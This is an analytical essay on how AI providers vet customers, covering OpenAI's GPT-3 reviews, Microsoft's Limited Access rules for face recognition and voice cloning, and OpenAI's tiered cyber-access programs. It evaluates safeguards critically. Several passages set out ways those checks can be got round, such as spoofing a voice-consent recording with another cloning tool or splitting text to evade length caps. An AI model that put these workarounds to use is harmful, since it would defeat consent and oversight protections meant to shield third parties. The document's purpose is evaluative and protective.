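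The risk is greater because some people who want company at three in the morning are in distress. The developer also may not know who the users are. In the *Safety guidance* thread, the maker of an open-ended chatbot called Raven pointed out that a voice interface would let children talk to it. An employee recommended content and toxicity filters and age-appropriate material.

The case therefore depends on the safeguards. The developer can filter each reply, write fixed responses for dangerous subjects and tell users that they are talking to an AI. In the video, the developer shows how the app handles inappropriate input by typing a sentence about suicide, and the app responds with a prepared message and a helpline number. This is a real safeguard, but the reviewer has seen it work on only one sentence, and people in distress may mention suicide less directly.

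In *using GPT-3?*, one developer claimed that OpenAI had approved an open-ended friendship bot after the developer added hard-coded replies on certain topics and a method that almost always prevented offensive text. The developer estimated that the bot was nice, and even empathetic, around 80 percent of the time. No one from OpenAI confirmed the story in the thread. If it is true, the reviewers cared about keeping out the worst replies and accepted a bot that was often unpleasant.

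The content filter rated text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had set the filter to err on the side of caution, which produced more false alarms. MacFayden generated about 50 outputs and found that the filter flagged almost every one, although he thought perhaps two were objectionable. The filter would seldom flag a shop app's answers about parcels, but a companion app would be useless if most of its replies about grief or illness were blocked. Its developer would therefore have a strong commercial reason to loosen the filter after approval.

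### What the reviewer could see

The reviewer had the developer's answers, the video, and perhaps some sample prompts. Only the video showed the application in use. Its value depends on what the reviewer wants to learn, but it is good evidence that a feature exists. If it shows the shop's app declining a question about an election, somebody has built that feature.

A developer's demo video is very weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a companion chatbot gives a harmful reply to one message in 100, and the video shows ten messages. The chance that all ten replies look fine is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, the reviewer would need 299 messages. Even that assumes the messages are a fair sample, but the developer chose them and could record the video again if the first attempt went badly.

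OpenAI could check a few of developers' claims against their API traffic. Developers set a maximum output length in each API request, so OpenAI could see whether an app approved for 60 tokens was asking for 500. Input limits were harder to verify because the form asked only for the number of characters the user types, while OpenAI receives that text combined with any text the developer's software adds. Developers also called OpenAI's content filter through the API, so OpenAI could in principle notice an app that never used the filter, but not one that ignored its results.

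In March 2021 OpenAI announced that it required safeguards before an application could launch, such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or a person in the loop. Reviewers had to take some of this on trust. They could read that an employee would check every output but couldn't watch this happen, and they couldn't know whether the version in an applicant's video was the one that would launch. OpenAI also monitored for misuse and "red teamed" applications, meaning that its people attacked them to find weaknesses. Red teaming can reveal problems that a video doesn't, because the attacker chooses the inputs. The announcement gives no figure for how many applications OpenAI tested this way.

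Developers who watched one another's products also had doubts. In a forum thread started by jan.buzan.1997, one complained that the marketing tool Copy.ai performed no content checks and would write advertising copy for offensive requests. Another asked how he knew that Copy.ai used GPT-3 for everything. The question was fair, because an outsider who sees an offensive advertisement can't tell which model wrote it or whether OpenAI had agreed to an exception.

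### Older approvals and unclear rules

That thread began with a complaint about unequal treatment. According to jan.buzan.1997, OpenAI had allowed a writing tool called Shortly to generate more than 100 words at a time. A larger competitor, Conversion.ai, then bought Shortly and offered its own subscribers long texts on any subject, while new developers were afraid to ask for more than 40 or 50 tokens. If this account is right, Conversion.ai in effect acquired the approval OpenAI had given Shortly by buying the company.

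An OpenAI employee acknowledged "a disparity in which features different organizations have approval for" and said that the company was working on it. OpenAI explained publicly that other factors could count in an application's favor, such as a "legacy approval" from before a rule changed or a partnership to help improve the guidelines. It wanted partners with established expertise in the riskier fields. Replika, a companion app, may have been one of them. Forum users reported that it had teamed up with OpenAI in September 2020 and that its founder spoke of using GPT-3 for one reply in five. Some Replika users described sexual conversations with the app, which the guidelines forbade, but Replika probably ran several models, so GPT-3 may not have written the sexual replies.

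A company that has hired staff and signed up customers because of an approval has a reasonable claim not to lose it overnight. Even the developer who started the thread about 30 tokens agreed that applying new limits to existing products would be unfair. But text of a given length is no safer when it comes from an older company's software. If the cap on length was necessary, OpenAI left the risk in place among its established customers, who probably had the most users. The pilot study suggests that the cap was not very useful, in which case it shut new developers out of a market for little gain in safety.

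Applicants also struggled to work out what the rules meant. One asked whether the 150-token limit for summarizers applied to each user or to each API call, and concluded from a reply that splitting a 600-token text into four calls might be acceptable. On that reading, software could get around the limit by splitting a text of any length. The employee in the *Safety guidance* thread called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case", but another participant then quoted the guidelines to show that they were allowed if they met a very high bar.

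The rules also changed. A health startup in jan.buzan.1997's thread said that new versions of the guidelines had ruled out more than 80 percent of its planned uses in the short time since it signed up. It warned that companies like it might turn to open-source models, "completely outside the bounds of any guideline framework". OpenAI's employee replied to such complaints that there was "some flexibility in things like token limits when other safety mechanisms can be met", and invited developers to ask. This flexibility is sensible, since a tool with a human editor can safely write longer texts than one without. But it helped only the developers who knew about it, and the startup complained that the written rules were strict enough to scare people off before they asked. Publishing examples of successful applications, as jkane requested, would have been an easy remedy.

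One developer who had been through several reviews reported that working within the rules had improved his prompts and his product. This is some evidence that reviews can improve safeguards as well as check for them, although it comes from one developer whose applications were still moving forward.

By March 2022, OpenAI had admitted that it was slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. Its guidelines had focused on the dangers it expected, such as political disinformation and malware. But it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI did not say how many of them worked through approved applications.

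## Turning an approval into conditions that can be checked

OpenAI's reviewers read each GPT-3 developer's own plan and judged whether it was good enough. Microsoft's Limited Access policy leaves less to judgment. A customer picks a use from a list, accepts the same conditions as everyone else, and sometimes has to pass a software check before the feature works. Because the conditions are standard, anyone who wants to rely on an approval can go through them one at a time and ask how Microsoft would find out that a customer had broken one.

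### From synthetic voices to faces

Microsoft developed the approach for Custom Neural Voice, a service that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice from recordings. When the service launched in 2021, VentureBeat reported that AT&T had used it to make a Bugs Bunny soundalike for a shop in Dallas, from about 2,000 phrases and lines supplied by a voice actor. A scammer could use the same service to fake a convincing phone call from someone's daughter asking for money.

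Microsoft (2022) describes how it dealt with this in its account of the Responsible AI Standard, the rules its own teams follow when they build AI products. After an internal review of sensitive uses, the company adopted a "layered control framework". It restricted which customers could have the service, defined acceptable uses, and added technical measures to make sure the speaker took part. It then announced similar controls for face recognition.

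Microsoft had already refused some face recognition customers individually. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, it turned down a California police department that wanted real-time recognition through body-worn cameras and dash cams, a use Microsoft called "premature". Its Limited Access policy replaced some of these individual decisions with published rules. The policy also covers other features, such as celebrity recognition, and once covered ordinary use of OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

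### Which face functions need approval

In Azure's Face API, detection finds the faces in a photograph and draws a box around each one. Verification compares two faces and estimates whether they belong to the same person, as when a bank checks a selfie against a passport photograph. Identification compares one face with a set of enrolled faces, as when a camera at an office door looks for a match among the staff. Verification and identification turn a face into a template, a set of numbers that represents it, but detection does not.

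Microsoft requires approval for face verification and identification, but any customer can detect faces, blur them or measure the angle of a head without registering.

Identification deserves more caution than verification, because its errors grow with the number of people enrolled. If the chance that two strangers match is *f*, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of *N* enrolled people is

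1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Suppose that *f* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure. A bank that compares a stranger with one passport photograph would wrongly match them 0.01 percent of the time. An office with 5,000 enrolled employees would match a stranger to somebody 39 percent of the time, and a stadium with 20,000 enrolled visitors about 86 percent of the time. The deployer can require a higher confidence score for a match, but it will then turn away more people it should admit. Microsoft warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the faces match.

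The approval requirement covers only Microsoft's own matching software. A customer could use the detection function, which needs no approval, to cut faces out of photographs and then compare them with other software. Microsoft would see only the detection requests.

Microsoft went further with functions meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, or to recognize smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup, and withdrew them from general use. It said that experts don't agree on what emotions are, that the link between expressions and feelings doesn't hold across regions and groups of people, and that customers could use such labels to discriminate. Microsoft closed these functions to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It kept the technology for a few accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, its app for people with limited sight.

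Withdrawing a function is the strongest condition a provider can set, because it doesn't rely on the customer's promise. But a customer could still show a face to a general-purpose model and ask how the person feels. Microsoft's code of conduct, which has covered all its AI services since February 2025, forbids this, so in its other services the rule against reading emotions depends on the contract. The code is looser than the 2022 withdrawal because it lets customers infer an age range, a smile or a hair color.

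### The approved uses and the police ban

Commercial customers can choose from six uses of the restricted face functions:

- proving that a live person is using an application;
- verifying identity, for instance to open an account or sit an online exam;
- letting people into a building without a card or ticket;
- recognizing people on shared devices, with their consent;
- finding duplicate or blocked users;
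- finding a face in a media or entertainment archive.

The list for public bodies overlaps with this one and adds several riskier uses. Public bodies may search for missing people, respond to life-threatening emergencies, or help officials prosecute or defend a suspect who has already been apprehended. For that last use, Microsoft requires authorization from a government authority in a country with an independent judiciary, and the suspect can't be a minor.

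Some of these uses show up in the API traffic. A bank approved for verification has no need to search a set of faces, so a sudden stream of identification requests would be suspicious. Other uses look the same to Microsoft. A list of employees allowed through a door and a list of shoppers banned from a store are both sets of templates, which Microsoft stores under random identifiers instead of names.

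Microsoft announced on 11 June 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was strong regulation grounded in human rights. The ban also covers customers who let a police department use the service. The current code of conduct specifies state and local departments, and a separate rule bars police anywhere in the world from using mobile cameras to identify people in real time in uncontrolled settings. Anyone who creates a Face resource in the Azure portal must first acknowledge the US ban.

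The portal can require the acknowledgement but can't check whether it is true. A police department that applied under its own name would presumably fail the vetting, but a security contractor that ran searches for the department could pass, and its requests would look like any other customer's.

### How a customer registers

Registration has five steps:

1. The customer fills in a form for each service, using an e-mail address at its organization. Microsoft refuses forms sent from personal addresses.
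2. The customer selects a use from the form. If none fits, it can suggest one but can't have the feature for that purpose.
3. Microsoft checks that the applicant is a managed customer, with an account team.
4. Microsoft answers within 5 to 10 business days, although some reviews take longer.
5. Microsoft may later ask the customer to confirm its details again.

In *Custom Avatar*, a thread on Microsoft's help forum, Amrutha M (2026) asked about an application for a synthetic video likeness, which falls under the same policy, after hearing nothing. A moderator replied that approval and manual activation typically take one to two weeks. Another explained that only managed customers qualify and suggested asking the sales team about that status, although Microsoft had said in its FAQ that it couldn't accept requests to become a managed customer.

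Having an account team is a poor proxy for safety. Requiring one excludes a small clinic that has careful staff but no account team, and admits a large retailer that has one even if nobody there reviews the software's mistakes.

Microsoft was stricter with its older customers than OpenAI had been with its "legacy" approvals. It required existing face recognition customers to apply for and receive approval by 30 June 2023 or lose access. Customers who had passed its earlier vetting for synthetic voices also had to register again. This creates some paperwork for customers, but it prevents approvals granted under old rules from continuing indefinitely.

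Microsoft's published steps don't include a demonstration of the finished product, such as the two-minute video OpenAI used. Microsoft learns at registration what a customer intends to do, and nearly everything after that depends on software or on the contract.

### The consent check for a synthetic voice

The best-developed software check concerns consent. When a customer wants a synthetic copy of somebody's voice, the check runs as follows:

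1. The customer obtains the speaker's written permission and gives the speaker Microsoft's explanation of the technology in advance. Under Microsoft's *Limited Access* terms for voice, the customer warrants that it has the permission.
2. The speaker records a set statement, in the same language as the recordings that will train the voice. The speaker gives their own name and the company's, and acknowledges that the company will create and use a synthetic version of their voice.
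3. The customer uploads the recording and enters both names, which must match the recording. In Speech Studio, one of the tools for this, it also describes its planned scenarios. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* requires these to be consistent with the application form.
4. Software transcribes the recording and compares it with the set text. Microsoft's *Consents*, the technical reference for this step, lists a mismatch between the two as a reason for failure.
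5. Speaker recognition software makes a voiceprint, a set of numbers describing a voice, from the statement and another from randomly chosen training audio. It tests whether the two match.
6. If the voices match, the customer can train the synthetic voice. Microsoft keeps the recorded statement and may keep a copy of the finished voice model.

Accounts of the fifth step differ on whether the comparison always happens. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Are you talking to me?*, presents it as happening before any customer can begin training. The Limited Access terms only reserve the right to do it, and Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech* states that the company "may" process the voiceprints to confirm a match "with reasonable confidence". An auditor who wants to cite the check as evidence should therefore ask whether Microsoft ran it on the voice in question.

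The check also happens only when the voice is created. Microsoft does not store the text that a customer sends for real-time speech or the audio that it returns, so it may have a recording of an actor agreeing to a synthetic voice but no record of what the customer has since used that voice to say.

### How the consent check can go wrong

Speaker recognition can accept the wrong speaker or reject the right one. Suppose 1,000 customers submit voices, and 10 of them had someone other than the speaker read the statement. Suppose also that the software accepts 1 in 100 wrong speakers and rejects 1 in 50 right ones. (Microsoft's description of the check doesn't give the real rates.) The software would catch nearly all ten, but it would also reject about 20 honest customers, so about two in three rejections would be errors. Honest customers could fail because of a cold or a change of microphone,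 for example. Microsoft asks them to record the statement in the same environment and speaking style as the training audio.

Someone set on cheating can also try again. If each wrong speaker has a 1 in 100 chance of passing and the attempts are independent, trying 20 different soundalikes gives an 18 percent chance that at least one passes. A limit on attempts would reduce that risk but would also lock out some honest customers, as happened with OpenAI's identity checks.

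A more serious weakness is that the software compares two voices but doesn't establish that a living person spoke. An attacker could use another company's cloning tool to produce the consent statement in the victim's voice, then upload it with real recordings of the victim. Both would sound like the same person. The attacker would know what the statement has to say, because Microsoft publishes the wording and only the names vary. Customers can also upload the statement as a prerecorded file. Microsoft may screen for synthetic recordings, but its descriptions of the check don't mention this.

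Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use with Speaker Recognition* acknowledges that software that accepts any words can't ensure that the speaker is actively taking part, and recommends having the speaker read a specific text. The set statement meets this recommendation. It protects well against someone who has only old recordings of the victim, but poorly against someone who can generate speech in the victim's voice from any text.

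The check can also work as intended and still allow a harmful voice. An actor who does a good impression of a celebrity can read the statement honestly, in the same voice as the training audio, and consent to a model that sounds like the celebrity. The AT&T rabbit was a legitimate product, but it shows that a consenting actor can supply someone else's voice. Only the code of conduct forbids impersonating people without their consent.

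A person can genuinely consent to the use of their voice without agreeing to everything the deployer does with it. The recorded statement names the company but not the uses, so a narrator who agreed to audiobooks might later hear her voice used to sell insurance. The restriction that would have protected her is in a written agreement that Microsoft doesn't ask to see.

Other companies use similar checks. OpenAI also requires a consent recording and a separate sample in the same voice. Speechify, which sells synthetic speech, used to accept a name and an e-mail address. Its newer API requires the speaker to read a phrase tied to a "challenge", and rejects the request if the speaker misreads the phrase or the voice doesn't match the sample. Issuing a new phrase for each request would prevent an attacker from using a stored recording and force them to clone the voice on demand.

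If a customer's product lets outsiders create copies of their own voices, Microsoft's code of conduct already requires the product to generate a new script for each training recording and to refuse existing recordings. Microsoft's own consent statement, however, is the same every time.

### The 2026 voice models

Microsoft kept the consent check when it changed the underlying technology. Its *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (April 2026) and *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (June 2026) describe the same process for cloning a voice. The customer applies through the Limited Access review for synthetic voices, uploads the consent statement with a sample of the voice, and can then generate speech.

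Copying a voice now takes only a very short sample. The June model card specifies 5 to 60 seconds, Microsoft's developer documentation specifies 10 to 120 seconds, and neither model needs further training. In 2021, an impostor needed a good deal of clean audio to make a high-quality copy, which gave most private people some protection. Now a clip from a wedding video might be enough, so protection depends more on the approval and the consent statement.

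The copies have also improved. In a test with 2,222 responses across 11 languages, listeners preferred speech generated by MAI-Voice-2 in 45.5 percent of responses and human recordings in 44 percent, and the rest were ties. The test didn't measure whether a cloned voice would fool speaker recognition software, but the improvement makes a synthetic consent statement a more realistic threat than it was in 2021.

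Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) nevertheless claims that the system enforces consent and that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." A comparison made with "reasonable confidence" can't support a claim of impossibility. A safety argument should rely on the more modest wording and treat the share of false consents that get through as a number Microsoft needs to measure.

### Enforced, checked and promised

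The table sorts the conditions in the face and voice programs by how Microsoft holds customers to them. "Software" means the service blocks the customer or lacks the function. "Paper" means Microsoft can check the condition against the customer's registration or account. "Promise" means the customer has agreed to the condition in a contract or code of conduct. The last column shows how Microsoft would most likely notice a breach.

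| Condition | Program | Backed by | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of restricted functions before approval | Both | Software | The request fails |
| No inference of emotion, gender or age through the Face API | Face | Software | Nothing to breach, since the function is gone |
| Consent statement recorded in the set words | Voice | Software | The upload fails |
| Same speaker in the statement and the training audio | Voice | Software, if Microsoft runs the comparison | The voiceprints differ |
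| No probing of the test for a live face | Face | Promise, with some blocking by software | Repeated attempts from one device |
| Managed customer with a work e-mail address | Both | Paper | Microsoft's account records |
| A use from the approved list | Both | Paper | The form |
| Voice scenarios consistent with the application | Voice | Paper | Comparison of the two descriptions |
| Details confirmed again on request | Both | Paper | A missing or different answer |
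| No use beyond the approved one | Both | Promise | Sometimes the type of request, otherwise a report |
| No use by or for US state or local police | Face | Promise, with a forced acknowledgement | The customer's name, or a report |
| No real-time identification through police mobile cameras | Face | Promise | A report |
| No ongoing surveillance without valid consent | Face | Promise | Perhaps the volume of requests |
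| Notice, consent and deletion for people whose faces are processed | Face | Promise | A complaint |
| Written permission from the speaker | Voice | Promise | The speaker's complaint |
| Listeners told that the voice is synthetic | Voice | Promise | Using the product |
| No impersonation without consent, and no politicians' voices at all | Voice | Promise | Listening to the voice |
| Opt-outs and fresh recordings where outsiders clone their own voices | Voice | Promise | Using the product |
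| Human oversight and continuous testing | Both | Promise | The customer's own records |
| Technical limits on inputs and outputs | Both | Promise | Testing the product |
| A channel for users' complaints, with reasonable responses | Both | Promise | Sending a complaint |
| Fraud detection, security and user authentication | Both | Promise | An audit or a break-in |
| No other harmful uses or content banned by the code | Both | Promise | A report |

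Software controls entry to the programs and the creation of a voice, but almost all later protection for end users depends on promises by the approved customer. Human oversight is the clearest example. Suppose a bank uses verification for 10,000 people opening accounts, and the software wrongly rejects 2 percent of them. If an employee reviews the rejections, most of those 200 people get their accounts, but if the bank has dismissed that employee, all 200 are refused. Microsoft receives the same 10,000 requests in both cases, so it cannot tell from them whether anyone reviews the rejections.

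A condition is only as credible as the provider's means of seeing it broken, and simple arithmetic bears this out. Suppose that 80 percent of customers keep a certain condition, and let *d* be the chance that the provider notices a breach within a year. If a year passes without any sign of trouble, the chance that a given customer has kept the condition is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *d*)).

A year without reported violations raises the figure from 80 to about 99 percent when *d* is 95 percent, but only to about 81 percent when *d* is 5 percent. A provider that has never heard of a customer neglecting human oversight has learned little, because it would rarely hear of such neglect even if it happened.

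Promises still have some value. Honest customers learn from them what to build, and Microsoft can use them as grounds to cut off dishonest customers. A customer with a large contract to lose may keep a promise even if nobody checks it.

Microsoft holds its own products to a higher standard. The Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) requires its teams to plan how they will test whether people can oversee a system in realistic conditions, run the test on a version close to release, and document the results. When a customer is responsible for the oversight, the team must give that customer guidance on how to evaluate it. Microsoft doesn't control customers' interfaces or staff, so it is reasonable for Microsoft to leave the evaluation to them, but it could ask to see their results.

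The unified code of 2025 made some promises harder to check. It replaced Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, which required customers who offered voice cloning to outsiders to use technical controls to limit the feature to the approved uses and categories of output, something an inspector could have tested. The new code's general duty to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs is broader but gives an inspector less to test against. Customers who break the terms now "may" lose access, at Microsoft's discretion, whereas the old wording was "will lose access".

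One new rule forbids identifying or verifying people by their faces or voices unless Microsoft has approved the customer for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. Taken literally, it would bar approved Face API customers from doing what they registered to do. Microsoft presumably intends its separate Limited Access terms to govern those customers, but it can't hold customers to a condition that neither side can state clearly.

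### Making a promise checkable

A provider can often reword a customer's promise so that it could detect a breach. The easiest change is to match permissions to uses. A bank approved for one-to-one verification could get access to that function alone, so any request to search a set of faces would fail. This would stop one obvious kind of drift from the approved use without monitoring, but it wouldn't distinguish a system that admits staff to an office from one that looks for banned shoppers, because both search a set of faces.

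To check human oversight, the provider could ask the bank to take 50 genuine customers whom the software had wrongly rejected, put them through its normal process before launch, and report how many its staff let in. Microsoft already offers tools for a related test, its Fairness Dashboard and the open-source package Fairlearn, which let customers measure how well face verification works for different groups in their own data. Microsoft could make the results a condition of approval, at least for uses that involve many children or older people, since it acknowledges that it hasn't heavily tested the Face API on people under 18 or over 65.

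A complaints channel is easier to check. The customer would enter the channel's address on the registration form, and the provider would send a test complaint to see whether anyone replied.

Disclosure is harder, because the provider would have to put the notice into the audio. Microsoft was working on a digital watermark for synthetic voices when it launched the service in 2021. A watermark would help an investigator trace a recording, but the person who answers the phone can't hear it. Software could easily add a spoken notice that the person would hear at the start of each call. Such a notice wouldn't work before every line of dialogue in a video game, so the provider would have to set the rule by use, which the registration form already records.

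## Giving vetted customers fewer restrictions

When OpenAI approves a customer for cybersecurity work, it loosens its own safeguards, whereas Microsoft's face recognition customers take on extra duties in return for approval. OpenAI's models normally refuse requests that look like preparation for a computer break-in, but they refuse approved customers less often. A wrong approval can do more damage here than in a program that only admits customers to an ordinary feature, because OpenAI has loosened the safeguards that might have stopped a harmful answer.

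### From the pilot to GPT-5.5

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work alone for hours or days. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating how dangerous its models could be. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards that came with the rating. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help stealing login details. It also ran classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically, and rerouted risky-looking traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

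OpenAI's classifiers could flag an engineer testing her own company's software as an attacker. She could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by sending a photograph of a government-issued ID, which Persona processed (Willison, 2026). A company could ask its OpenAI representative to approve a whole team, and researchers who needed an even less restricted model could apply to an invitation-only program. OpenAI hoped that very few customers would need special access, and it planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests.

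Ten weeks later OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. The model could examine compiled software for weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI offered it to customers in the highest tiers, starting with security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted. These customers might have to give up zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of a customer's requests and answers. OpenAI was especially wary of customers who came through another company's platform, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

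OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. Every customer could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Customers with trusted access used the same model with fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and checking that a fix works. Defenders of critical infrastructure could get a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model. It was meant for tasks such as penetration testing, in which a company has people try to break into its own systems.

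### One request, different answers

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. One asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known security flaw, which a defender might need to test a fix. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation as a possible risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions of the software. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

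The other request was to run the demonstration against a live system. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, and offered to help the user check systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the test and reported that it had worked against the practice server.

Neither request contained evidence that the user had permission to attack anything. The answers differed because the requests came from different kinds of account. A model can't check with a server's owner that they hired the tester, so OpenAI relies on approved customers' promises to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Most of Microsoft's conditions on face recognition also rely on customers' promises, but here the model will help a customer break the promise.

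In August, OpenAI reported how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive techniques in an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, the lower of two new trusted-access tiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 percent.

Blue makes so little difference on this test because it removes only one of OpenAI's two ways of refusing a request. OpenAI explains that Blue removes the screening system outside the model, which can block requests, but leaves in place the model's own training, which can lead it to decline them. Blue may still help a good deal with everyday defensive work, where the screening raises false alarms, but the test doesn't cover that. The test also counts only whether a model complies with a request, so it can't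 show how often GPT-5.6-Cyber would stop a vetted customer who had strayed beyond the systems they are allowed to test.

Approved customers now also get models that are better at some tasks, as well as models that refuse less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks, such as turning known flaws into working attacks, though the model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test where it wrote less detailed reports on the flaws it found. In November OpenAI claimed that the next model, GPT-6 Cyber, outperformed its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

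### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI introduced the two tiers on 10 August 2026, with Daybreak Blue as the recommended starting point and Daybreak Red for more dangerous work. By the end of November the arrangement looked like this:

| Access | Who can get it | What OpenAI requires | What the models will do | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer with access to the model | No cyber approval | Code review, patching, general defense | Ordinary refusals |
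| Blue, individual | Adults with an eligible paid plan, in supported regions | Identity check, strict account security, a physical hardware key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models, for malware analysis, incident response and similar work | Sign-in without a password; internal use only |
| Blue, organization | Businesses and governments | Review of the organization, its security skills and its planned work | The same | Internal use only; an owner turns access on for chosen users or projects |
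| Red | Organizations, with rare exceptions for individuals | A separate approval with stronger verification | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on newer general models, for penetration testing and controlled research on vulnerabilities | The same, with tighter access controls |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations that OpenAI approves for this model | A security set-up that OpenAI verifies | The most advanced cyber work OpenAI supports | For API use, a fixed list of network addresses |

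OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization and skills, but its set-up steps for individuals don't include a fixed proof of employment. It also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is hard to apply consistently. A well-known researcher could meet it easily, while someone who looks after the computers of three small hospitals might struggle to, even though those hospitals would be attractive targets.

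The rules on hardware keys are much more exact. A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret and never releases it. When a user registers one, OpenAI checks the key's signed information about its make and model. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. The account must have a second secure sign-in method, and OpenAI turns off passwords, sign-in codes by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. A user who has lost every key can start recovery with a saved code and get back in after 48 hours, but one who has also lost the recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Users who let their account security lapse can lose access to Daybreak, and must then verify their identity again and go through another review.

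OpenAI later moved its September deadline for the keys to 1 October for existing individual users. Organizations follow a separate process. In May they could attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up login details, whereas individuals had to provide proof.

Despite the warning in April, customers approved for Daybreak don't necessarily lose zero data retention. Daybreak doesn't include it, but approval doesn't change a customer's existing data settings. To use zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber, a project also needs an OpenAI arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Customers can also access Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service, but they still need OpenAI's approval.

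OpenAI makes an exception to its ban on using Daybreak in products for outsiders. Its partner program lets approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into what they sell, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. These companies are deployers, so OpenAI again depends on them to run safeguards for end users.

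### Access to Astra's advanced cyber functions

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. At launch, it would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but would not write attacks. OpenAI promised to eventually give Daybreak users the more advanced functions, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

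By late November an organization could get them as follows:

1. An administrator applies for Red on the organization's behalf, describing its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use.
2. OpenAI reviews the application. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approval for Blue doesn't include Red.
3. OpenAI sets up the organization's account and notifies the administrator. Nothing changes for users yet, because the reduced refusals are off by default.
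4. An owner turns Daybreak on for chosen employees or for an API project set aside for internal security work.
5. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the employee switches Daybreak on before making a request. While the switch is off, Astra applies its standard safeguards. Software that uses the API can name the tier in each request.

In mid-November, only Red customers could get reduced refusals on Astra. By the end of the month, OpenAI had extended this to employees with Blue access at organizations with Red approval. Other Blue customers, including every independent researcher with an individual account, still had the standard safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter and requires Red to be approved and switched on for the request.

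This step-by-step arrangement limits accidents well. An organization's ordinary staff don't get a permissive model just because its security team has one, and an approved engineer who works in Codex uses the restricted version until she needs the permissive one. The API protected less against accidents at first, because a request that named no tier got the highest one available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI made standard safeguards the default for such requests. The arrangement is less effective against a dishonest insider, who can switch to the permissive version as easily as an honest one.

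### Anthropic's short list and Microsoft's switches

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to the cybersecurity industry a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing program gave roughly 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, early access to the model for defensive work.

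In April, OpenAI contrasted its own approach with this sort of selection. The company considered it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. Its basic trusted access does differ, since anyone eligible can apply. But OpenAI also chooses centrally who gets its strongest cyber models. It first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of customers, and UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reported that it planned to include all Red customers within weeks.

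A company with a short list of 50 customers can know each one's security team and ask about anything odd, which it can't do with thousands. But a short list disadvantages everybody who isn't on it, and one that starts with Apple and Google favors the organizations that already have the best defenders.

Anthropic later released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Someone who got around the stricter safeguards would therefore reach abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for vetted customers. OpenAI runs the same risk with Astra. A separately trained model such as GPT-6 Cyber reduces this risk, because someone who defeats the public model's safeguards still can't access the specialized one.

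Microsoft, by contrast, offers fewer restrictions for all kinds of work, because some customers need to process harmful text. A company that sorts hate speech for a social network, for example, can't work with a filter that blocks hate speech. Microsoft's Azure cloud service applies guardrails, previously called content filters, to the AI models it sells. Any customer can adjust how severe a text must be before the guardrails act, but must apply to turn them partly or fully off.

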